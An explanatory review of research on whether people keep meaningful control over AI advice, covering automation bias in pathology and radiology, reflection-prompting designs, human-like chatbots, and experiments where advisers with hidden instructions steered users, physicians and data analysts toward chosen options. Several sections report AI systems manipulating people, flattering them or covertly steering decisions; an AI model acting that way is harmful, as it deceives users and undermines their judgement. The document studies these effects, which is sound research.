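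In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts replaced their own assessment with a contradictory one from the AI. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse.

The moral argument is that a person should be involved in high-stakes decisions to weigh the reasons that apply to the particular patient and answer for the result. A radiologist might see that a lung nodule has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked for years, both recognised warning signs, but send him home because the software labelled the nodule benign. Her only justification would be that the software is usually right, which is a reason to trust it but doesn't explain why she should discount the warning signs. Even if the nodule turned out to be benign, by deferring in this way she would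 have failed to exercise the judgement she was there to provide.

Jovchevski and colleagues add that such deference can compromise her autonomy, since she acts against her own belief. If she is unsure of herself, part of the cause may be a workplace that demands extensive justification for every override and so teaches her not to see herself as an authority. They accept, however, that deference may be rational, and human intervention may even be undesirable, where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task those people can't check.

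A system's reliability can be a very good reason to follow it, which weakens the moral argument. Most patients would prefer a correct diagnosis that their doctor accepted from a system over a wrong one that she reasoned out herself. The argument is more convincing when the user knows something specific that the system has not taken into account. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who knows that the software was trained on data from too few gig workers. He judges a gig worker creditworthy but records a refusal, citing the software's good track record. That track record comes mostly from other kinds of applicant, so it doesn't resolve his doubt.

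Defeaters are meant to bring such doubts to the user's attention. In philosophy, a defeater is a reason to give up a belief or hold it less firmly. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the grounds for a recommendation, for instance by pointing out that the scan is blurred. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, such as blood results that fit condition B when the system has recommended treating condition A. Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters better suited to countering automation bias, because they give the user contrary evidence to weigh. But this fits badly with their own diagnosis, since someone who follows the software despite contrary evidence already has such evidence. Her problem is that she trusts the software too much, which an undercutting defeater addresses more directly.

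*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) explains why users need this kind of help. Most tools give some sign when they fail. A radiologist can see that a patient in an MRI scanner is not holding his breath, and pause the scan. An AI system usually gives no comparable sign when a patient is unlike those in its training data, so she can't tell when to rely on it and when to examine its output closely. Buijsman and colleagues count this as a loss of autonomy, because autonomy on their account requires both competence and values of one's own. Besides defeaters, they recommend a suitable division of roles between people and AI, training that protects skills, and "choice frictions" that help users keep to their own values. They don't regard every loss of autonomy as bad, since a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may not mind if the code she produces with AI is better.

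Defeaters remain a proposal and would be difficult to implement. The software has to detect that a recommendation may be wrong, and Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that measuring an AI's uncertainty is still a serious challenge. If defeaters appear only sometimes, users may also take their absence as a sign that the recommendation is correct.

### Experiments with questions and two-sided evidence

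It is still unknown whether reflection machines help doctors catch wrong recommendations. Fischer and Schraffenberger's poster *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning* (2026) mentions a planned study, but they had not yet found a suitable task for it. The available evidence comes from related designs.

In an early experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Some received an AI's recommendation with an explanation, some received the explanation reframed as a question, and some received no feedback. Those who received questions were the best at identifying flawed statements, though spotting bad arguments is a different skill from spotting an AI's mistakes. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique but advises designers to test measures against overreliance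 with their actual users, because such measures can backfire. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants found a system less complex after it had asked them AI-generated questions, but they were not generally more satisfied with it. These ratings can't establish whether their decisions improved.

Two-sided decision aids present evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes an aid for skin lesions that filters out unlikely diagnoses, then lists the plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, with the evidence for and against each.

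Benk and Miller tested a similar approach in their word-puzzle experiment. Compared with people who had no AI, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence before saying a theme was present. Their criterion for saying so was 0.09 lower, which was not statistically significant, while a recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19. Each figure has a standard error of 0.06, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the two designs differ.

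In a group that had both a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives, the criterion fell by 0.21, so the tools did not detectably offset the recommendation. This result is discouraging for reflection machines, which also leave the recommendation in place, although a pointed question might work better than a tool that users can ignore.

Results in medicine are mixed. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, examined a design that explains each possible outcome instead of giving advice. Fischer (2024), in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, reports that in an earlier study by Cabitza's group, evidence for and against a decision did not make doctors more accurate, though they liked the chance to reflect. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, then tested "Judicial AI", which presents contrasting explanations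 and leaves the user to decide, as a judge would. They report that accuracy rose by 0.24 overall, with a significant improvement among experienced users on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced users benefited less, perhaps because the format demanded too much of them.

The result for experienced users is weak evidence because, with two levels of experience and two levels of difficulty, at least one of the four comparisons will reach p = 0.045 by chance about one time in six. The result also conflicts with the spine experts' view that novices would gain most from questions. Research on cognitive forcing gives some support to the idea that competence helps, though. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a study by De Jong and colleagues in which people engaged with forcing designs when they felt able to reason independently, and otherwise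 relied on the AI.

A decision aid may be able to protect its users' skills while still making recommendations. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with 628 people in which the AI explained how its choice differed from the one a person would probably make. Compared with ordinary one-sided explanations, these explanations improved people's ability to decide independently without making their decisions less accurate.

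### Time, annoyance and routine

Benk and Miller's participants spent extra time exploring the evidence, but this did not make them significantly more accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that friction is unsuitable when people must decide within seconds.

Questions can also become a nuisance. If a doctor who is right nine times in ten has to answer a question after every decision, nine questions in ten will challenge a correct decision. She may soon stop reading them. Fischer and Schraffenberger expect people to abandon a tool that keeps asking the same things. Asking fewer people is one solution, but *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* points out that somebody then has to judge who needs questioning. If the software makes that judgment, professionals lose some control over their own development.

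Jovchevski and colleagues hope to prevent rubber-stamping with unpredictable follow-up questions that require a detailed reply. A randomised trial reported in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) gives some reason for caution. An AI agent guided people's reflection, following a script that told it to get a decision at each step. The more often it demanded a decision, the more doubt participants had afterwards. Others answered the same questions in a journal without harm. The paper recommends asking for a decision once and accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer. Some of the link between repeated demands and doubt may come from participants' existing hesitation, since an agent with this script would press hesitant people more often. Asking for a reason is also different from demanding a decision, and doubt can be useful if the decision was wrong.

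### Who chooses the question

Whoever chooses the questions can steer the user's answer. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this a limited risk because reflection machines "do not output facts", but the back-pain prototype's questions do contain facts. One asks whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", and adds that this would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%. That makes surgery look more promising, although a pattern among past patients doesn't establish that raising this patient's expectations would make surgery more effective for him.

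The prototype reduces the steering by letting the doctor choose which treatment the question is about and whether to look for changes that raise or lower its prospects. Automating the questions creates another risk. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write them, a few mentioned variables that were not in the data, such as haemoglobin levels. Haselager and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of a reflection machine become participants in the decision, which could create new gaps in responsibility.

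An ordinary chatbot may steer people towards what they already think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks, in which the AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. If a hospital used such a chatbot as a reflection machine without correcting for this, the chatbot could mostly reassure doctors.

Before adopting any of these designs, a hospital could measure how much the questions steer doctors. To find a question's flip rate, it would choose at random whether the question favoured surgery or the pain programme. A third group could see only "Are you sure?", to separate the effect of the question's content from the effect of being interrupted. By planting errors in some recommendations, the hospital could also test whether the questions helped doctors recognise wrong recommendations or only made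 them override recommendations more often.

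## Human-like chatbots and the effect of making them less human-like

Most general-purpose chatbots write in the first person, sympathise with the user and ask friendly questions. If people check a chatbot's advice less because it seems human, a company could give them back some control by making it seem less human. Experiments have found that removing human-like cues makes a chatbot seem less human but has little effect on trust. The largest of these experiments did not measure whether users rejected more bad advice. In other experiments, changing what a chatbot argued for greatly changed participants' decisions, and most participants reported nothing wrong.

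### The cues and how researchers measure them

*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) adopts a scheme by Xiao and colleagues that sorts cues by whether they make software look, talk, act or think like a human. A photograph beside the chatbot's messages affects how it looks, and "I'm so sorry to hear that" affects how it talks. Companies can also give a chatbot a name, a voice or a memory of earlier conversations. *Not What, But How* (2026) lists nine cues that can appear in a single written reply, including claims to a personal history, expressions of desire or emotion, and validation (affirming the user's opinions or feelings).

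In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested whole conversations because an audit of single replies can miss cues that emerge later. They defined 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person (including the use of "I"), claims to have a body, expressions of internal states such as emotions, and relationship-building.

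They wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, ranging from friendship to planning a trip, which gave 960 openings. A language model played the user and kept each conversation going for five turns. Three other models judged every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. For the remaining behaviour, software counted first-person pronouns.

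The four systems tested, all from 2024, behaved similarly. Each validated the user and used first-person pronouns in more than half of its messages. Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the opening reply at least half of the time. A reply was more likely to contain human-like behaviour if the previous reply did. The frequencies are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because many of the opening questions invited the chatbot to talk about itself.

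To test whether these behaviours affect real users, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Google's Gemini that showed either many or few of them. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the version with many scored 4.0 and the version with few scored 3.25. Participants also wrote a short paragraph describing the chatbot, and software scored whether the wording better suited a person or a thing. Most people still described the version with few of the behaviours in human terms. Its median description was three times as likely to suit a person as a thing, compared with about four times for the other version.

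### Effects on trust

How human a chatbot seems matters for control only if it changes what people do. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested whether seeming more human affected trust in a simulated financial adviser. Their 1,256 participants, mostly Americans, asked it how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. The researchers made eight versions of the adviser by varying three cues: its picture (a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer), its name ("David" or "bot#156") and its writing style (friendly or machine-like).

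Friendly writing raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photograph by 0.20. The name made almost no difference. None of the cues, alone or in combination, significantly changed participants' trust in the adviser's competence or goodwill.

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anthropomorphism makes people see less risk in the advice by increasing both kinds of trust. They base this on correlations. Participants who saw the adviser as more human also trusted its competence (r = 0.39) and goodwill (r = 0.59) more. But the researchers could control only which version of the adviser people used, not how human it seemed to them. Someone who likes chatbots may rate them as both human-like and trustworthy, without either opinion causing the other.

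The correlations also only partly support the conclusion. Participants who trusted the adviser's competence saw less risk in its recommendation, but those who trusted its goodwill saw slightly more after controlling for the other measures. Overall, people who found the adviser more human-like rated the investment as slightly riskier.

The experiment does not rule out an effect of human-like cues on trust. Friendly writing raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the 0.59 correlation between perceived human-likeness and trust in goodwill were entirely causal, this kind of trust would rise by 0.18 × 0.59, or about 0.10 standard deviations. With about 628 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size the theory predicts. Such an effect would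 be small, and the experiment did not record whether anyone would have followed the advice.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) did a study at Google, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its speed, expressed warmth and asked social questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

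People rated the human-like version 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale and sent it more messages. They then played a game with a financial incentive, choosing how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The average amounts were almost identical across versions, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. People also did not see the human-like version as more intelligent or competent, which may be why they did not trust it more.

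This average may conceal differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased the trust that people reported, whereas in Japan one of the human-like versions reduced it. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these differences are tentative. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to medical or financial advice. Participants talked with the chatbot about cooking for a few minutes before deciding whether to entrust points to it, and did not have to decide whether to believe medical advice from it.

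### Whether people still follow wrong answers

An earlier experiment found that one human-like cue, first-person doubt, can protect users. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

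A company that removed every "I" from its chatbot's replies might therefore lose a useful warning of uncertainty. The experiment doesn't establish that the pronoun itself helped, because one wording can show a statistically significant effect and the other a non-significant one even when both work equally well. It does show that a first-person style need not make people more credulous, since a chatbot can use "I" to express doubt as well as to claim feelings.

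Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tried to change what people believe a chatbot is. They showed some participants a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and showed the others no video. In their second experiment, 604 people then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time.

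The companion video led people to credit language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, but it hardly affected how much they relied on Theta.

| Video | Share of Theta's answers that participants agreed with |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Language models as machines | 75.1% |
| Language models as tools | 74.4% |
| Language models as companions | 76.6% |

Across all groups, participants agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones. Chen and colleagues had picked questions that few people could answer, and they suspect that some participants already held the same mistaken beliefs.

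The machine video's one effect was to make participants agree less often with replies in which Theta contradicted itself, for example by stating that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Participants as a whole agreed with 62% of these replies, and those who had seen the machine video agreed with 57%. Chen and colleagues had planted contradictions in right and wrong answers equally often, so this extra scepticism meant rejecting good answers as well as bad ones.

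*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also varied how people heard AI described, and concluded that human-like language made no meaningful difference to their perceptions. But most of its comparisons for language models were inconclusive, which is weaker than evidence of no effect. Neither study changed the chatbot's own behaviour.

A direct test would give people the same right and wrong advice from a human-like chatbot and from a plain one. Researchers could then compare how well users told good advice from bad and how readily they rejected advice of any kind. If each person judged one wrong recommendation, the study would need nearly 400 people per chatbot to reliably detect a drop in the share who followed it from 60% with the human-like version to 50% with the plain one. Reani and colleagues and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues both recruited enough people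 for such a comparison, but neither team gave participants wrong advice.

### The case for human-like design

Without such a test, a company that makes its chatbot colder gives up known benefits for an uncertain gain in vigilance. In another experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 1,100 people in ten countries, 76% wanted a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. When asked what made it seem human, people mostly mentioned practical qualities, such as how well the conversation flowed and whether it understood their point of view. A chatbot without these qualities would be harder to use. People who find a chatbot unpleasant may also make the mistake of ignoring it when it is right.

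Friendly chatbots can still change people's minds for the better. Although the AI in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* flattered people and favoured their side, its advice moved them away from their initial leanings on average. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. More flattery weakened the effect, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the harm from flattery.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which advice from a flattering chatbot about personal quarrels made people less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right. Chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm the user's view. A chatbot can be kind to someone who has behaved badly without taking their side, so designers can treat friendliness and agreement separately. They should still test a friendly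 chatbot for accuracy, because language models tuned to sound warm have made more factual errors.

Memory has more complicated effects. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who discussed their personal relationships with an AI model on five consecutive days. After the first day, those with a personalised model reported following its advice less than those with an ordinary one, perhaps because its apparent knowledge of them felt intrusive. Over the remaining days, people in every group reported following the advice more.

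By the end of the study, participants who had used the ordinary model or the one with memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Memory can't be the whole cause, because the ordinary model had the same effect. If regular chatbot use makes people less comfortable consulting others, it weakens an important check on the chatbot's advice, and removing the chatbot's memory would not solve the problem.

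### Advisers with a hidden aim

A chatbot's operator chooses its aims as well as its manner, and the user can't see those aims. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported an experiment on this, which *PNAS* published in September 2026. Each of 233 participants considered three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. The researchers gave each decision four options and designed one to be the best. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

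Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes three advisers, each given the participant's personality profile. The first tried to help. The second had hidden instructions to promote a particular inferior option, which awarded it 100 points if the participant ended up preferring that option, 50 for either of the other inferior ones and none for the best. The third had the same aim and a set of established manipulation tactics.

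The hidden aim shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported that people chose poor options "about five to eight times more often", but those figures refer to odds. In the 2025 version of the study, the share of emotional decisions that moved to a harmful option rose from 12.8% to 42.3%, a fivefold increase in the odds but only a little over three times the frequency.

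Most participants were satisfied with the advice. In the financial decisions, 87% called the adviser with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 86.5% and 87.2%, so a company could not have used a satisfaction survey to tell the two advisers apart.

Sabour and colleagues (2025) report that 13% of people who discussed purchases with the adviser that had only a hidden aim mentioned possible ulterior motives without prompting, compared with 29% for the adviser that also used tactics. For emotional decisions, the figures were only 8% and 10%. Direct questions would probably have produced higher figures, as they did in the heart-sound trial. The adviser that used tactics aroused more suspicion about purchases but swayed people about as much as the other adviser, so suspicion was evidently not enough to protect the group as a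 whole.

Sabour and colleagues varied the adviser's aim but not how human it seemed, so their experiment can't establish whether a less human-like adviser would have had less influence. It does show that people are poor at noticing when an adviser works against them, at least in hypothetical decisions where they have nothing to lose.

Professional expertise did not solve the problem. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from their field, neurocritical care. Each physician used the same AI model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards correct decisions and the other towards harmful ones. The physicians did not know this.

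When the AI had harmful instructions, physicians made the harmful decision 49% of the time, compared with 2% when it had helpful ones. Their share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmfully instructed AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two in the experiment suspected systematic steering. Physicians made the final decision in every case, but the outcomes largely matched the aims of whoever had written the AI's instructions.

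Few hospitals will install an AI with orders to harm patients. A bank that earns more from one fund than from another is a more ordinary danger, and Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested it with real payments. Participants chose between two providers of the same index fund. One charged a lower commission on each purchase and the other a lower management fee at the end, so the better provider depended only on how much the participant had decided to invest:

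final value = (investment − commission) × (1 − management fee) × market growth

Anyone with a calculator could have checked the chatbot's recommendation. Suppose one provider charges a commission of 1 and a management fee of 10%, and the other charges a commission of 5 and a management fee of 2%. For an investment of 20, the first leaves 19 × 0.90 = 17.1 before growth, and the second leaves 15 × 0.98 = 14.7. For an investment of 100, the second is better because it leaves 93.1, compared with 89.1 for the first.

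A random draw decided which provider the chatbot promoted. Compared with participants who had no advice, the share choosing the better provider rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The gap between these results, the flip rate, was about 53 points. Lay people who earned a commission for promoting a provider had much less influence, with a flip rate 23.5 points below that of a chatbot presented as the bank's own.

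### Decision points in a conversation

Someone who talks to a chatbot about money or a failing marriage may gradually reach a decision without a distinct moment of choice, unlike a loan officer, who has to click to approve a loan. Designers can create such a moment by having the chatbot disclose that it is a machine, interrupt long sessions, express doubt, link to sources or hand the user over to a person. If the chatbot can also act for the user, it can ask for confirmation first.

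Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot does little to change how they respond, and they can still treat it much as they would a person. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, all 1,100 participants knew that they were talking to a chatbot. Afterwards, 68% rated it as human-like and 75% rated it as conscious. Being asked about consciousness may have raised the second figure, since fewer than 0.5% mentioned it when they described the chatbot in their own words.

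Greubel and colleagues also found that a chatbot presented as the bank's own, with a disclosed conflict of interest, was as influential as the neutral one. They cite a study by Salvi and colleagues in which labelling sponsored products did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence either. In a University of Bayreuth (2026) press release, Herweg argued that providers should have to align AI advice with customers' interests and submit to monitoring and audits.

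Warnings about bias have also been ineffective with writing tools. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted their opinions on subjects such as the death penalty. Warning participants about the bias beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not reverse it. Disclosing that a chatbot is not a person is still worthwhile because people have a right to know, but it doesn't show them which part of its advice is wrong.

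Expressions of doubt can help users choose which of a chatbot's replies to check, if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. They don't help if the chatbot begins every reply with "I'm not sure".

The evidence for linking to sources is stronger. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them rely more on the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

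The benefit of citing sources depends on what the sources contain and whether anyone opens them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give the answer little support. A company could run a test that includes some wrong answers, link each one to a source that contradicts it, and count how many users open the links and change their minds. If hardly anyone opens them, the links do little to help users catch errors and may do harm by making answers look well researched.

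Handing the user over to a person can make bad advice more persuasive, even though it seems the safest choice. Greubel and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which customers were more willing to follow AI advice when a human adviser was involved. This greater willingness is good only if the adviser catches the AI's mistakes, which a company can test by deliberately adding errors to the AI's advice.

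Several governments have begun to require some of these measures, mainly for companion chatbots, which offer users an ongoing social relationship. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not be repeated more than once a day. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Both states require operators to have a procedure for referring people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

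China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for human-like interactive services in December 2025. The draft measures called for a pop-up after two hours of continuous use and further reminders when users show signs of dependence. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user explicitly mentioned suicide.

There is little evidence on whether timed reminders change what users do. The experiments on disclosure suggest that reminding users the chatbot is a machine will have a limited effect, because most already know. A notice after three hours would also usually come too late to prevent bad decisions, since Sabour and colleagues' advisers could change people's preferences within one short conversation. Lawmakers were more concerned with dependence and self-harm, and a break might help with those even if users learn nothing new from the notice.

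Operators could test the reminder's effect by randomly varying its timing and wording, then measuring how many users end the session, how soon they return and whether they contact someone else. California's reporting rules won't provide this evidence. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Those reports will show how often a chatbot displayed a helpline number, but not how many people called it.

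## Data analysts whose AI agent was assigned an opinion at random

The advisers in Sabour and colleagues' experiment promoted options that the researchers had designed to be worse, so anyone they persuaded made a mistake. In much professional work, no option is clearly worse. An analyst has to decide what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence, and competent colleagues may decide differently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the AI agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

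In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial of 50 analysts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the paper in October 2026.

### A farm programme and five coin tosses

The analysts all practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of something. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, on synthetic data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that its farms could choose to join. The analysts had to estimate how much the service helped and recommend whether to roll it out to every farm or discontinue it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% to justify the programme.

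This took five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists from Anthropic's account.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms the estimate covers | All members | Enrolled farms only |
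| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

The second decision shows why reasonable analysts disagree. Levels adjustment compares the productivity of enrolled farms with that of other farms, allowing for known differences. If well-run farms were the keenest to join, this method may attribute the effect of their good management to the service. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time, which removes any advantage that stayed constant. But it overstates the service's effect if the enrolled farms were already improving faster than the others.

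For each analyst and each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent's hidden instructions required it to argue honestly for its side, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No analyst guessed that someone had set the agent's opinions in advance.

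On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. Because a coin toss had picked that option, they would have matched it about 50% of the time if the agent had no influence. The flip rate, or the difference that the agent's support made to how often analysts chose an option, was:

86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

In other words, about 72% of these choices would have come out the other way if the coin had landed on its other side.

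### From a choice of measure to a recommendation

The agent's opinion on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With about 25 analysts in each randomly assigned group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more, so the trial cannot establish whether the agent's final advice had no effect, a small one or a moderate one.

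The agent could affect the recommendation without arguing for one, however. Suppose the service raises crop yield per hectare by 6%, partly because advisers persuade farmers to buy better seed and more fertiliser, which raises their operating costs by 4%. (These figures are invented.) Yield per unit of operating cost then rises by much less:

1.06 / 1.04 − 1 ≈ 1.9%

An analyst whose agent argued for yield per hectare reports a gain of 6%, which clears the board's threshold, and recommends a rollout. Another analyst, whose agent argued for yield per unit of cost, reports 1.9% and recommends ending the programme. Both calculated correctly and both recommendations follow from the estimates, so the coin toss that picked the measure decided whether the programme was rolled out or ended.

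The trial's results fit this account. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each analyst's recommendation using only the opinions assigned to the agent on the four analytical decisions. Their predictions were correct for 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The four random assignments have 16 possible combinations, with about three analysts for each, so the 82% could change a good deal in a new sample.

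Analysts' own estimates often settled their recommendations, which left the agent little room to influence them. Analysts were 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

A cooperative that asks its analyst to approve the final recommendation is therefore asking for her judgement too late. She could have changed the outcome when she chose the measure, but by the end she would have to revisit that choice to reach a different answer.

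### What the analysts said about their own influence

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The answers don't quite show that the analysts were deceiving themselves. Someone who has to explain why she used yield per hectare will naturally give a reason, such as the scarcity of land, and leave out who suggested it. Nearly half of the analysts did not claim the recommendation as mainly their own, and the 52% who did were rating a step where the agent's direct effect was small and uncertain. An analyst could be right that she weighed up that last step herself and still have reached it through four choices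 that the agent had mostly settled.

Self-reports are a poor test of control because an analyst who worked out the argument about land herself gives the same answer as one who took it from the agent. Asking analysts how sure they feel doesn't help either, since KIberblick reports that those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

People also miss this kind of influence without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, relied on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgement. If data analysts resemble estate agents, the experienced reviewers an organisation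 trusts most may give the least accurate accounts of what influenced them.

### Persuasion or deference

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no error and wasn't overreliant in the usual sense. She may just have been persuaded by a good argument. In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, and Herdağdelen and colleagues think that many analysts had no opinion at that point. Accepting a sensible suggestion when you have no view is ordinary teamwork. The trial had no group with a human adviser, so it doesn't show whether a persuasive colleague would have had less influence than the agent.

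This explanation fits less well for analysts who already had a view. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Analysts gave their view first in only about a quarter of decisions, so these figures are based on far fewer cases than the 86% is. They may still have changed their minds for good reasons. But the agent could move people towards either option, depending on which one it was randomly assigned to favour, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

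This falls short of meaningful human control even if every analyst was persuaded, because an analyst who has heard only the case for yield per hectare is not well informed about the choice between the two measures. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The result for the cooperative is the same either way, since a different toss would usually have produced a different analysis.

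One such analysis does little harm, since the alternative would have been no better. The danger grows when many organisations use the same agent. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any opinions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If unaided analysts split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions, two of them would make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both used an agent that always favours the same options, and each followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on all four about 33% of the time. A government that commissioned two studies might take their agreement as independent confirmation when it came largely from one model's default choices. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

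The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun, which limits what the trial can support. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a method after seeing the results. The delay hardly threatens the main finding. Even if those 17 had followed the agent every time, the other 33 would have had to follow it about 79% of the time to produce the overall 86%, and that would still be a flip rate of 58 points. The delay matters more for the effect on the recommendation, where a different method of analysis might have moved the p-value from 0.069 to below the conventional 0.05.

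The comparison with people who worked without AI is weaker, because there were only 11 of them and they had chosen to work that way. Six of their 11 analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of the analyses done with the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. The difference in flaw rates is unlikely to be chance, but people who turn down an AI agent may differ in skill or motivation from people who accept one. With so few analyses, the true flaw rate without AI could also be anywhere from about 28% to 79%.

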